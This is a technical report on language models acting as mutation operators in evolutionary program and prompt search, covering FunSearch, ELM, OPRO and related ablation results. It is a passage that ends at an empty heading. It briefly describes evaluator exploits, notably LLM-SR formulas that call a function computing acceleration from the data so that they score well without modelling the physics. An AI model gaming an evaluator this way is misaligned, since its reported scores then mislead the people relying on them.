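# Language models as in-context mutation operators in evolutionary search and prompt optimization

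## How a language model can take the place of random mutation

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer search that keeps a set of trial solutions, makes altered copies of the good ones, tests the copies and discards the weak ones. The idea dates from the 1950s, and for most of its history the alterations were random. Since about 2022, a growing number of systems have instead used a large language model to make the alterations. A large language model is a neural network trained on a huge body of text to continue any text it receives. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, evolve computer programs in this way, and OPRO, from the same company, evolves the written instructions that people give to language models. In most of these systems the network does not change during the search, so any information gained about the problem must be kept in the stored solutions and in the text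 that the model receives.

### The classical loop

Eiben and Schoenauer's *Evolutionary Computing* describes the scheme that the classical variants of evolutionary computation share. A program starts with a population, a stored set of candidates that are each a possible solution, such as a string of bits or a route through some cities. An evaluator runs or measures each candidate and returns a score, called its fitness. Selection decides which candidates become parents and which stay in the population. In tournament selection, for example, the program draws a few candidates at random and takes the best. Two kinds of operator then turn parents into new candidates. Crossover combines parts of two or more parents, and mutation changes a single parent. The evaluator scores the new candidates, selection decides which of the old and new ones to keep, and the cycle repeats until time runs out or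 a candidate is good enough.

*Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (2017) describes a very simple evolutionary search. The program picks parents at random, flips each of a parent's n bits with a fixed probability p, and keeps the highest-scoring candidates from the parents and children combined. Mutation produces a particular child that differs from its parent in k bits with probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which doesn't depend on the score or on what the bits stand for. With 100 bits and p = 1/100, the chance of flipping one particular useful bit and leaving the rest alone is about 0.4%, the same as for a harmful bit. Only the selection step favors higher scores. Such a search wastes most of its trials, which is tolerable as long as each trial takes little compute.

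### A prompted model as the operator

A call to a language model is also a random draw (Chacón Sartori, Rodríguez-Corominas and Blum, 2026, *From Hand-Crafted to LLM-Based Variation Operators in Metaheuristics*). The model receives a prompt, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), draws one, adds it to the text and repeats until the text is complete. The same prompt can therefore give many different answers. To use the model as a mutation operator, a program writes one or more existing candidates into the prompt, asks for a better one and extracts the new candidate from the answer.

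The rest of the evolutionary loop can stay the same. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a simple version. Their program chooses parents from the top fifth of the population, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen, and puts them into the prompt. It collects ten new candidates per generation and keeps the best of the old and new ones.

A random change to one character of a working program usually stops it from running, whereas a language model asked to improve a Python function tends to return another Python function for the same task. *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (Brandenberger, Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) calls the classical operators uninformed because they shuffle symbols without regard to meaning. It classifies model calls by the number of candidates they receive. A call with no candidates generates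 one from scratch, a call with one is mutation, and a call with two or more is recombination, the counterpart of crossover.

An informed edit by a language model takes more computation than a random mutation. A classical evolutionary search can run millions of trials, while systems built on language models often keep only dozens or a few hundred candidates. Eiben and Schoenauer attribute 99% of the computation in most practical applications of the older methods to scoring candidates, but with a language model, writing a candidate can take more computation than testing it. Comparisons between the two approaches therefore depend a good deal on whether one counts evaluations, model calls or money.

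An invented example shows one round. A shop wants to sort customers' emails into billing, delivery and other, and a language model does the sorting on the strength of a short written instruction. The candidates are instructions. The evaluator tries each one on 20 emails whose correct category the shop already knows, and counts the right answers. The population holds three candidates:

| Instruction | Score |
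|---|---|
| Classify this email. | 9 |
| Classify this email as billing, delivery or other. | 14 |
| Read the email and answer with one word: billing, delivery or other. | 16 |

The search program copies all three into a prompt with their scores, worst first, and asks for a new instruction that would score higher. A list of earlier candidates shown with their scores, or in order of score, is called a scored history. The model writes, "Decide what the customer wants done, then answer with one word: billing, delivery or other." The evaluator runs this instruction on the 20 emails and counts 18 right. The program keeps only three instructions, so it drops the one that scored 9 and stores the new one. The next prompt will show the instructions that scored 14, 16 and 18. If the new instruction had scored 8, the program would have dropped it instead, and the next prompt would have been unchanged.

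The model may have inferred from the rising scores that naming the categories and asking for one word both help, or it might have written much the same instruction after seeing only the best earlier one, or none of them. One round is not enough to determine which.

In practice, the loop also needs a checking step, because models return malformed candidates. Chacón Sartori and colleagues describe a round on a five-city route problem in which the model's first answer visits one city twice and omits another. The program reports these errors to the model, the second answer is a valid route, and the length falls from 9.236 to 8.000.

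### What changes the proposal distribution

Chacón Sartori and colleagues write the operator as a proposal distribution, q(x′ | r), the probability of getting the new candidate x′ when the prompt contains r. The notation covers the whole step, including any checking and repair. It leaves out the model's weights, the parameters set in training, because they stay fixed in most of these searches. In this report, the operator is written q(x′ | r; θ), where θ stands for the weights. Search methods differ in what changes this distribution from one round to the next.

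Repeated sampling, also called best-of-n, sends the same prompt n times and keeps the best answer, so every answer comes from the same distribution. If a single draw reaches some target with probability p, then n independent draws reach it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A one-in-a-thousand answer therefore turns up in 250 draws about 22% of the time. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reported that a model of that year fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each, counting a bug as fixed if any attempt succeeded. A search that makes hundreds of model calls has to beat this baseline before its results can be credited to feedback.

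Random mutation draws a child x′ from a distribution q(x′ | x) that depends only on the parent x. The rule for making edits stays the same throughout the search, but the likely children change when selection picks a better parent.

In-context feedback changes the prompt. Each round, the program rebuilds r from stored candidates, scores and sometimes error messages, while the model's weights θ stay frozen. *DeltaEvolve* (Jiang, Ding and Zhu, 2026) concludes that, with the weights fixed, only the context can stand in for learned parameters, and the rule that builds the context plays the part that a weight update plays in training. Each call has room for a limited amount of text and starts from the same weights. A lesson that the program leaves out of the next prompt therefore has no effect on the next candidate.

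The remaining option is to change the weights θ by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts, which adjusts the weights so that similar texts become more probable. In a search, the chosen texts can be the high-scoring candidates.

Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts. The evaluator scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, give the plainest form of the update, which in the present notation is

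θ_new = θ + η ∇E[score(x′)]

where E is the average over candidates drawn from q, ∇ gives the direction in which a change of weights raises that average fastest, and η sets the size of the step. After such an update the model draws from a different distribution even if the prompt is empty. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compare a frozen model in a search loop to a student who can never internalize the ideas behind an assignment. That is fair as a description of the weights, though it leaves open how much a well-chosen prompt can make up for.

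A small theorem gives some feel for what is at stake when the distribution moves. In a toy model by Brandenberger and colleagues, a candidate is a single number and its score is that number. Generation from scratch draws from the standard bell curve. Mutation turns a parent x into μx + σZ, where Z is fresh random noise and μ says how much of the parent's value the child keeps on average. Leaving recombination aside, the best score after a budget of n goes as follows:

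- With generation alone it grows like √(2 ln n), so a million draws reach only about 5.
- With mutation and μ below 1, the growth has the same form and gains at most a constant factor.
- With μ equal to 1, it grows in proportion to n.
- With μ above 1, it grows exponentially.

These rates don't carry over to real tasks, because real tasks have a highest possible score and the toy model doesn't. The thresholds are more useful. Steady growth at μ = 1 requires only that children are on average no worse than their parents and that selection keeps the better ones. A language model could therefore improve greatly on random mutation without any insight, just by avoiding edits that do serious damage.

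### Three possible sources of progress

Any of these loops can be judged separately on how strongly it optimizes its score and how cleverly it chooses candidates. Its strength is how far it raises the score on a given budget, compared with simpler methods on the same budget. When the evaluator has flaws, a strong search may also find evaluator exploits, which are candidates that score well through such a flaw without doing the intended task. Cleverness depends on how the model produces the next candidate. It may infer from the results so far what to try next, or it may supply plausible variants for the evaluator to filter. A search can be strong without being clever, since bit-flipping over millions of trials can raise a score substantially without any inference.

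A rising score can come from what the model already knows, from selection by the evaluator, or from the model's use of earlier candidates and their scores. Only the last would show the model learning from the search.

The model's existing knowledge is easy to underrate, since the model may have been able to produce a good candidate from the first call. Zhang and colleagues ran 15 models through the same loop on eight tasks, and measured each model's starting ability as its best score over twelve attempts without evolution. Starting ability correlated quite closely with the final result, but models that started almost level often finished far apart.

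Selection determines both which candidate wins and which one the model edits. *Lineage Is Memory* (Yang and Shi, 2026) isolated the second effect in 1,750 runs by having every proposal edit either the original starting candidate or the best candidate so far, and keeping the best result at the end in both cases. Editing the best so far raised accuracy on unseen test cases by an average of 0.238 across seven tasks. It did better even when the model saw only four raw failures per round, while the model that restarted from the original each time saw a summary of all of them. Most of the tasks hid rules that the model could recover only from feedback. Yang and Shi acknowledge that this design favours methods that accumulate rules, so the result probably overstates the benefit. Editing the best candidate also changes which failures the model can still be shown, so the gain doesn't come only from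 keeping good text.

Jiang and colleagues tested how much the scored history matters in an AlphaEvolve-style search on five problems, by either hiding the scores or picking the programs in the prompt at random. On one problem, a black-box optimization task, the normal search reached 2.642. It reached 2.578 with the scores hidden but the best programs still in the prompt, and only 1.429 with the scores visible but the programs picked at random. The other four problems gave the same pattern, and on one of them hiding the scores slightly improved the result. Even with the scores hidden, a prompt full of the best programs still contains information from the evaluator, because its scores determined which programs were shown.

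Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, also removed selection. Their models saw earlier attempts, good and bad, each with its score, and did better than when sampled with no history. The researchers then inverted the scores, so that the worst attempts had the highest ones. Performance on the coding tasks dropped a little but stayed well above the no-history baseline. Random scores worked about as well as true ones. The models did, however, copy earlier attempts. With no scores in the prompt, showing a model ten earlier programs raised the share of its new programs that matched one of them from 16% to 34%, and the increase in matches was larger for the lowest-scoring program than for the highest-scoring one. If models mostly imitate what they see, that may explain why the choice of what to show them matters so much in Jiang and colleagues' search.

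Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) interpret the same kind of set-up the opposite way in *Reward Is Enough*. They showed a model all its past answers with numerical rewards, found that the answers improved as the history grew, and concluded that the model was carrying out reinforcement learning inside its prompt. But improvement with a longer history fits either account. Inverting the scores distinguishes them better, and the results count against Song and colleagues' interpretation for the models that Kwon and colleagues tried, which ranged from open models with 4 billion parameters to GPT-5-mini. The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable and may make better use of numerical scores.

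## Evolution through Large Models and FunSearch: model-written edits against random edits

Mutation has always been difficult in genetic programming, the branch of evolutionary computation that evolves computer programs, because random edits often break a working program. Practitioners have limited the damage by choosing in advance which functions, variables and control structures a search may use, but this takes expertise and narrows what can evolve. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) instead mutated programs with a language model trained on human programmers' edits.

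### A model trained on code changes

The model had 300 million parameters and was trained on diffs from GitHub. A diff records which lines someone removed from a file and which they added, and it comes with a short message about the purpose of the change. The model learned to predict the diff from the file and the message. In a search, the file is the parent, and the search program picks a fixed message, such as "Small change to make_walker function." The model then writes a plausible edit.

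Lehman and colleagues first tested this operator without any search. They took a correct Python function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two, and put up to five bugs into it. Four of the bugs each misname one variable (b1 becomes c1, for example), and the fifth makes the function divide by three instead of two. They compared the operator with the mutation operator of Tiny GP, a small genetic-programming library. Each operator made many independent attempts to fix the function, and an attempt succeeded only if a single edit made the function pass its tests. They favored Tiny GP's operator by limiting it to swapping one symbol for another, which is exactly what the bugs required, and by tuning its mutation rate by hand for the task.

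The random operator's success rate fell exponentially as the number of bugs grew, and with all five in place it failed in all of its 100,000 attempts. A random operator has to repair every bug in the same step, so the probabilities multiply. If its chance of repairing each bug were 1 in 20 (an invented figure), its chance of repairing all five would be 1 in 3.2 million. The diff model's success rate held up as the researchers added the four misnamed variables. It dropped when they added the wrong division, a different kind of mistake, but the model still repaired all five bugs in some attempts.

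The function's first line lists the correct variable names, so anyone who can read it can see that the four misnamed variables are one mistake made four times. The model could also read a comment stating what the function should return, and it received the message "Fixed bugs." Tiny GP can use none of this text. The test therefore shows how much more probability an informed operator gives to several matching changes at once. It doesn't test learning from scores, since the prompt contained none. The result was similar in a second task, where the bugs were one or two plus signs in a quadratic formula changed to minus signs. Adding the second bug did not affect the model's success rate but sharply reduced the random operator's.

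The researchers also tried general OpenAI models of the time, giving them either written instructions or a specially designed prompt. These models repaired the bugs at least as often as the diff model, so a language model didn't need special training on diffs to serve as a mutation operator.

The main experiment searched for fast robots in Sodarace, a simulated world of two-dimensional robots made of point masses and springs. Each candidate is a Python program that lists a robot's parts, and its score is the distance the robot travels in a fixed time. The search used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best candidate of each kind instead of only the best overall. It sorted the robots by height, width and mass into a grid of 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 cells. At each step, the search picked an occupied cell at random, had the model edit the robot in it, and simulated the result. The new robot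 was placed in its cell if that cell was empty or held a slower robot. Each run began with one mediocre hand-written design and tried 1,024,000 edits. Runs from nearly all the starting designs filled most of the grid.

In these runs the model saw one parent and no scores. It only supplied edits, and progress accumulated in the grid. The published Sodarace comparisons are between starting designs and between versions of the model, and none includes a random operator. They show that the loop works in a domain that was missing from the model's training data, but not how well a classical operator would have done with the same million trials. Runs from a circular starting design also produced fast, high-scoring robots with chaotic movements that seemed to suit only the flat test ground, and Lehman and colleagues kept them out of the data for the later stages of the project.

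Evolution through Large Models also fine-tuned its model, after an initial series of runs, on the edits that had been accepted into the grid. More of the model's edits then produced runnable programs, and new searches filled more cells with better robots. Another round of fine-tuning helped less in preliminary tests. Most later systems, including FunSearch, kept the weights fixed and put more into the prompt.

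### Parents as examples

A diff model edits one parent at a time. *Language Model Crossover* (Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) showed that an ordinary language model can combine several parents with no special training and hardly any instruction. The method uses few-shot prompting, in which a model picks up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt. The search program lists the parents, the model continues the list, and the program reads the new lines as children. With six-character strings of 0s and 1s and a small open model, three parents were enough to produce valid new strings reliably. The children also resembled their parents. When the parents were nearly all 1s, the children were closer to all 1s than to all 0s.

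That resemblance is enough for selection to work, but it doesn't make the model better than a random operator. What a model learns from human text is little help with plain bit strings. On the toy problem of evolving a ten-bit string of 1s, language model crossover reached the goal in 16 of 20 runs, while classical crossover with an occasional bit flip reached it in all 20.

Prior knowledge can help more in symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a dataset. Meyerson and colleagues used Galactica, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on scientific papers, and did about as well as gplearn, a popular genetic-programming tool, for the same number of evaluations, with somewhat shorter formulas. When they replaced Galactica with Pythia, a model of about the same size without scientific specialization, the results were worse than gplearn's. The rest of the loop was identical, so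 the operator's usefulness depended on the model's training data. A run of 5,000 generations took about 100 hours on one graphics processor.

### How FunSearch works

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied the idea of parents as examples to open problems in mathematics. Their system, FunSearch, is best known for its work on cap sets. A cap set is a collection of vectors, each a list of n numbers that are 0, 1 or 2, in which no three vectors add up to zero in every position, counting 3 and 6 as zero. Geometrically, no three of them lie on a line. The problem is to find the largest cap set for a given n. For n = 2, the largest has four of the nine possible vectors. For n = 8 there are 6,561 possible vectors, and mathematicians know the exact maximum size only up to n = 6.

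The user writes most of the program as a fixed skeleton, which for cap sets is a greedy procedure. The skeleton calls a function named priority on every vector, adds the vector with the highest value to the set, rules out every vector that would complete a line, and repeats until none is left. The evaluator runs the whole program and returns the size of the set.

FunSearch changes only the priority function. The first version returns 0 for every vector, so the skeleton tries the vectors in numerical order. It keeps exactly those that contain no 2, because any vector with a 2 completes a line with two it has already kept. For n = 8 that gives 2⁸ = 256 vectors, and a larger set requires a better priority function.

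A round begins in the program database, which holds ten separate populations called islands. FunSearch picks an island at random and draws two priority functions from it, with a preference for high scores. It sorts the two by score, renames the weaker one priority_v0 and the stronger one priority_v1, and ends the prompt with the opening line of a function that doesn't exist yet:

```
def priority_v0(el, n):
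    ...   (the lower-scoring parent)

def priority_v1(el, n):
    ...   (the higher-scoring parent)

def priority_v2(el, n):
```

The model writes the missing function body. Most of the experiments used Codey, a code-writing model from Google's PaLM 2 family, chosen for speed over quality because a search needs around a million samples. The prompt contains no numerical scores. It indicates quality only through the order of the parents and their version numbers, from which a model trained on a lot of code can guess that v2 should improve on v1. FunSearch also leaves the evaluator and the greedy procedure out of the prompt, so the model gets little information about the problem.

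FunSearch generates four programs from each prompt and runs each one in a sandbox, a sealed environment that limits time and memory (30 seconds and 2 gigabytes for cap sets). It discards programs that crash, exceed the limits or return invalid output, and stores the rest in their parents' island.

Within an island, programs with the same score on every test input form a cluster. To find a parent, FunSearch first picks a cluster and then a program inside it, favoring short programs. A cluster with score sᵢ has the probability

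Pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

of being picked. T is a temperature that begins at 0.1, falls steadily toward zero as the island fills up, and jumps back to 0.1 after every 30,000 programs. The number of programs in a cluster doesn't enter the formula, so an idea can't take over an island just by being copied often. The selection is nonetheless severe. If the score is the size of a cap set for a single n, one extra vector at T = 0.1 makes a cluster e¹⁰ times as likely to be picked, or about 22,000 times. Nearly every prompt then shows the model the best programs that the island has.

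A search this greedy gets stuck easily, so FunSearch uses the islands to limit the harm. Every four hours, it empties the five islands whose best programs have the lowest scores. It restarts each with only the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

### What it found, and how often

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs reached that size. At that rate, a 90% chance of at least one success requires about 80 runs.

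Other problems were much easier, such as online bin packing, where a program must put items of different sizes into as few bins as possible without knowing which items come next. The usual rule, best fit, puts each item in the fullest bin where it fits, and on one set of tests it used 3.90% more bins than a theoretical minimum. FunSearch's rules averaged 0.44% more over ten runs, and all ten beat best fit. Many of these rules use a nearly full bin only when the fit is very tight, and otherwise leave enough room for a later item.

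FunSearch also raised the lower bound on how fast cap sets grow. The largest cap set in n dimensions grows roughly like Cⁿ, and earlier work had shown that C lies between 2.2180 and 2.756. Mathematicians raise the lower bound with admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. An admissible set found by FunSearch raised the bound to 2.2184. The researchers then read the program that produced it and noticed that it treated certain groups of positions symmetrically. They rewrote the skeleton to search only symmetric sets, a far smaller space, and the bound rose to 2.2195 and then to 2.2202. Most of the improvement therefore came after people changed the search to use a pattern they had noticed in its output.

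The figures 512 and 2.2202 were records in December 2023 and may have been beaten in the three years since. The constructions remain valid, because a lower bound stays true after someone finds a better one, and anyone can run the programs and check the sets.

FunSearch later moved to newer models. A December 2024 update to the system's announcement, *FunSearch* (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023), covers programming contests that ask for the best approximate solution to a hard problem. People wrote the backbone of each program, and the general-purpose model Gemini 1.5 Flash evolved the function that steers it. The results could beat those of the top percentile of competitors. FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, can evolve more than one short function.

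### Taking FunSearch apart

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* contains the experiments that bear most directly on where the progress came from. They use an admissible set called I(15,10). Its vectors have 15 positions, ten of them nonzero, and a full-size set has one vector for each of the 3,003 ways to choose those ten positions. Finding one took about two million programs. The researchers removed or replaced one part of FunSearch at a time, ran each version five times for about 2.5 million programs, and counted the runs that found the full set:

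| Version | Successful runs out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Complete system with Codey | 2 |
| One parent in the prompt instead of two | 1 |
| One island instead of ten | 0 |
| No evolution (the starting prompt every time) | 0 |
| No skeleton | 0 |
| StarCoder, an open model, in place of Codey | 0 |
| Random mutation in place of a model | 0 |

Without evolution, the system is just repeated sampling. On average, this version found far smaller sets than the complete system, even after millions of attempts, so with this model the evolutionary loop added much that more sampling could not. This is partly because repeated sampling always has the model improve a function that returns 0, while the evolving version gives it a function that already works well. That better starting point would help even a model that learned nothing from comparing v0 with v1.

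The search can succeed with only one parent in the prompt, which leaves the model nothing to compare it with. One run in five succeeded this way, against two with the complete system, which is no evidence of a difference. But the second parent probably helps a little, because the complete system found larger sets on average and the single-parent version was also less successful on cap sets in eight dimensions.

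With only five runs per version, the zeros are also weak evidence. If the complete system and the one-island version were equally good and had two successes between them in ten runs, both successes would come from the complete system 22% of the time. The average set sizes are better evidence, and by that measure evolution and the skeleton matter most. Without the skeleton, the model has to write code that lists all the vectors in a good order, instead of a short function that rates one vector.

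Romera-Paredes and colleagues doubt that the model uses much context about the problem, and describe it as a source of valid and varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". They say most of its suggestions are marginal improvements, which the evolutionary algorithm turns into discoveries. This is consistent with the prompt, which tells the model almost nothing about the problem, and with a success rate of 4 in 140.

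### The hand-built random operator

If the model mainly supplies valid variants, a good random operator might be able to replace it. The researchers built one to find out. It works on a program's syntax tree, the structure that Python makes of the code before running it, and it has a list of permitted operations:

- six that combine two values: addition, multiplication, division, integer division, exponentiation and remainder
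- reading an entry from an array
- 14 standard numerical functions, such as logarithm, square root, absolute value, sum, median and maximum

For each mutation, the operator inserts a new variable at a random place in the program and assigns it the result of a randomly chosen operation. The inputs are existing variables or random constants, and the constants are drawn from either a normal distribution or the integers between −10 and 10. The operator also deletes each existing operation with probability 0.1. If an operation takes two inputs, it is changed to a different operation with probability 0.2, and one of its inputs is replaced with probability 0.2.

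The researchers tuned this operator using their knowledge of FunSearch's best programs, trying to ensure that it could reproduce at least some of them. They repeatedly had to add unsupported operations by hand. They count this work in the language model's favor, because the model can write ordinary Python for any problem from the start.

The random operator did clearly worse than both language models. It ran past 50 million programs, about 25 times as many as FunSearch needed to find a full set, and plateaued. Every run was at least 240 vectors short of the full size. StarCoder never found the full set either, but its sets were large enough to improve on the previous lower bound for C.

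Yet a set 240 vectors short of 3,003 is 92% of the full size. In the supplement, the researchers say the random operator exceeded their expectations, and they credit the skeleton and the evolutionary machinery. The shortfall is more serious than it looks, because the last 8% is the hard part and has the mathematical value. Still, an operator with no understanding could get most of the way to a complete set, as long as it worked inside a skeleton that people had already narrowed to symmetric sets.

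The experiment changes only the operator and keeps the skeleton, evaluator and database the same, so the gap comes from the operator. It is less clear why the random operator falls short. Its list of operations has no comparisons, branches or loops, whereas one of FunSearch's published functions for the full I(15,10) consists almost entirely of loops over the positions, with if-statements that compare neighboring entries. Some numerical functions can imitate a comparison (the sign of a difference, for instance), but only clumsily. The plateau may therefore be due as much to missing building blocks as to undirected edits. A richer list might have raised the plateau, or might have made useful edits so rare that the search slowed down further.

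The experiment also doesn't show what the model does with its two parents. A model that ignored the version numbers and wrote sensible variations on the stronger program would also beat random edits. The random operator starts from one program, so its closest match is the version of FunSearch with one parent, which found the full set once in five runs. Even in that version, the model still has all its knowledge of how people write functions, so the comparison shows that this knowledge helps the search. Evidence about the operator alone has to come from observing how a model changes a program over many edits without selection.

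The supplement estimates that two million programs from StarCoder would cost $800 to $1,400, using 15 GPUs and five ordinary servers for two days. Random edits need no GPUs, but every program still has to be run. When evaluation is slow, 50 million random candidates can easily cost more than two million better ones from a model.

### The same swap in 2026

Rossetti, Bäck and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMO-SR*, made a similar substitution in symbolic regression, but used a standard random operator rather than a custom one. Their system keeps ten formulas. At each step, it gives one formula and its prediction error to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and asks for a refinement. A separate numerical routine then fits the constants. Selection weighs accuracy against length. For the ablation, the researchers replaced the model's edits with ordinary genetic-programming mutation, which swaps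 a random part of the formula for a new randomly generated one. They also tried alternating between the two. Over five runs on each of two oscillator problems, model edits alone produced the most accurate formulas.

This result points in the same direction as FunSearch's, and it uses an existing random operator instead of one invented for the comparison. The comparison is weak because the two operators again work from different information. The language model's prompt identifies the data as coming from a damped oscillator with a driving force, and the inputs as position and velocity. A model trained on physics textbooks can use this to guess which terms to try. Rossetti and colleagues also tested the full system on four randomly generated equations, where knowledge of physics doesn't help, and in a typical run it recovered every term of the simplest one. On those equations, however, they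 compared it only with another system built on a language model.

The evaluation budget matters at least as much. In its main experiments, EvoMO-SR generates 1,000 formulas per run, and the researchers limited three established genetic-programming tools to 1,000 evaluations each. On 44 physics problems, the typical error of one of these tools, PySR, was thousands of times larger than EvoMO-SR's. Genetic programming can run millions of evaluations, though, so 1,000 is very few. The result shows that model-written edits make far better use of each evaluation, but not which method would win with equal computing time.

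The same experiments showed a drawback of an operator that can make such a wide range of edits. Rossetti and colleagues also ran LLM-SR, an earlier system in which a language model writes the formulas, on the two oscillator problems, where the task was to predict acceleration. Some of LLM-SR's formulas called a ready-made Python function that computes how fast the recorded velocity changes. That rate is the acceleration, so such a formula can score almost perfectly without containing any law of motion. This evaluator exploit appeared in 1 of 20 runs on one problem, and formulas that used the function appeared in 6 of 20 on the other. Random mutation with a fixed list of arithmetic operations could not have called the function unless someone had put it on the list.

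## OPRO: showing the model its past attempts and their scores

OPRO, short for Optimization by PROmpting, puts up to 20 earlier candidates in the prompt, each with its score. FunSearch, by contrast, shows its model two programs at a time without their scores. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used OPRO mainly to find short instructions that make a language model more accurate. They hoped the model proposing new instructions would identify what the high-scoring ones have in common and build on it.

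### The prompt and the loop

OPRO uses language models in two roles. The optimizer writes new instructions, and the scorer uses each instruction to answer a set of training problems. An instruction's score is the percentage of problems the scorer answers correctly. The main test used about 260 training problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems.

At each step, the search program builds a prompt for the optimizer from these parts:

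- the 20 best instructions found so far, in ascending order of score, with each score rounded to a whole number
- three training problems chosen at random, with their answers and a marker where the instruction would go
- a request for a new instruction that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible

The program sends this prompt to the optimizer eight times, scores the eight new instructions and stores them. It then rebuilds the list and repeats the process, by default for 200 steps. Only the top 20 instructions stay in the prompt, so weaker attempts drop out as better ones are found.

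### Fitting a line without the formula

Yang and colleagues first tried the method on linear regression, a small mathematical problem where it is easier to see how the model uses its history. The aim is to find the slope w and intercept b of the line that best fits a set of points. They generated 50 points from a known line, with x running from 1 to 50, and added a little random noise. The score is the squared error, so lower is better.

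The prompt contains pairs (w, b) and their errors. It leaves out the formula because a model that had it could often calculate the answer. The search starts with five random pairs, with w and b each between 10 and 20. After that, the prompt shows the best 20 pairs so far, and the model proposes up to eight new ones per step. If the error falls as the pairs go from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), a sensible next guess is (8, 4), and GPT-4 was the most likely of the three models tested to make that guess.

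These are GPT-4's averages over five runs:

| True (w, b) | Position | Steps | Distinct pairs tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| (15, 14) | inside the starting range | 4.0 | 17.2 |
| (17, 17) | inside | 6.0 | 26.0 |
| (16, 10) | inside | 6.2 | 24.2 |
| (3, 5) | just outside | 12.2 | 33.0 |
| (25, 23) | just outside | 12.2 | 44.2 |
| (2, 30) | far outside | 38.0 | 99.0 |
| (36, −1) | far outside | 50.4 | 116.4 |

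The starting range contains 121 whole-number pairs, so trying them in random order would take 61 attempts on average to hit a target inside it. GPT-4 needed less than half as many, but it was slow compared with a numerical method. The squared error is a quadratic function of w and b with six coefficients, so a numerical method can calculate the function from six suitably placed pairs and reach the target on the seventh, however far away it is. GPT-4 wasn't told that the function was quadratic, but a model that fitted any reasonable curve to its history should not have needed seven times as many pairs for the farthest target as for the nearest.

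The two far targets are harder not only because of distance but also because lowering the error can mean moving b away from its correct value. For the target (36, −1), every starting pair has w far too small and b too large. Raising b makes up part of the shortfall from w, so a search that follows the errors would keep raising b until w was almost right. The target (2, 30) has the same problem in reverse. For the two targets just outside the starting range, w and b are both too large or both too small at the start, so following the errors moves them toward the answer. A model that follows local trends would struggle with exactly the two targets that were hardest for GPT-4, but so would a simpler search that keeps whatever lowers the error.

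### Routes between cities

The second problem was the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Yang and colleagues generated five maps of each size and started each search with five random routes. They compared OPRO with two simple rules. Nearest neighbor always goes to the closest unvisited city. Farthest insertion builds a route one city at a time. It inserts each city where it lengthens the route least, and it starts with the cities that lengthen the route most. The table shows what percentage longer the resulting routes were than the shortest ones. Text-bison is a Google model from the PaLM 2 family.

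| Cities | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Text-bison | Nearest neighbor | Farthest insertion | Shortest route found by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 3.2 | 5 of 5 |
| 15 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4.4 | 9.4 | 1.2 | 4 of 5 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 30.4 | 16.0 | 0.2 | 2 of 5 |
| 50 | 11.0 | 133.0 | 219.8 | 19.7 | 9.8 | 0 of 5 |

Ten cities allow 181,440 different round trips, and GPT-4 found the shortest after about ten steps, or at most about 80 proposals. This is weaker evidence of learning than the regression result, because the prompt also gives the cities' coordinates, and a model can use those to lay out a sensible route without using the earlier routes. With 50 cities, GPT-4 did about as well as the simple rules, and the other two models did much worse. Yang and colleagues say they didn't design OPRO to compete with specialized solvers.

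### Instructions for solving problems

OPRO's best-known discovery is the instruction "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." With PaLM 2-L as the scorer, it reached 80.2% on GSM8K's test problems. "Let's think step by step," a standard phrase that researchers had found by hand, reached 71.8%, and using no instruction gave 34.0%. The gain was smaller with text-bison as the scorer, where OPRO's best instruction reached 68.5% and the best human-written one 65.6%. In that setting, two of the four optimizer models produced nothing better than the human-written instruction.

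Most of the improvement came early. In the run that found the "deep breath" instruction at step 107, the search had already reached "Let's do the math!" by step 6, which scored 78.2% on the training problems, compared with 80.2% for the "deep breath" instruction. Yang and colleagues also found that several steps after a very good instruction appeared, the average score of the eight new instructions tended to jump. During those steps, the model wrote instructions similar to the good one, and these replaced weaker ones in the list. Once only strong examples remained, all eight new instructions improved. This could happen even if the model only imitated its examples.

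Small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects on an instruction's score, which makes trends hard to find. "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines them, scored only 49.4%. A model that combined the two because both had scored well would have written a worse instruction than either.

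The search also overfits. Training accuracy was often 5 to 20 points higher than test accuracy, particularly on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks where the search used at most 50 problems per task. Luck alone can produce a gap of that size. An instruction that is truly 70% accurate has a standard error of about 6.5 points on 50 problems. If 100 such instructions made independent errors, the top scorer would land about 16 points above its true accuracy on average. Real errors are correlated because every instruction is tested on the same problems, which reduces this effect, but the search tries up to 1,600 instructions, which increases it. Training scores were still useful, since accuracy rose and fell with them on a validation set that Yang and colleagues held out. Most of the final instructions also beat human-written ones on the test problems.

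### Which parts of the prompt matter

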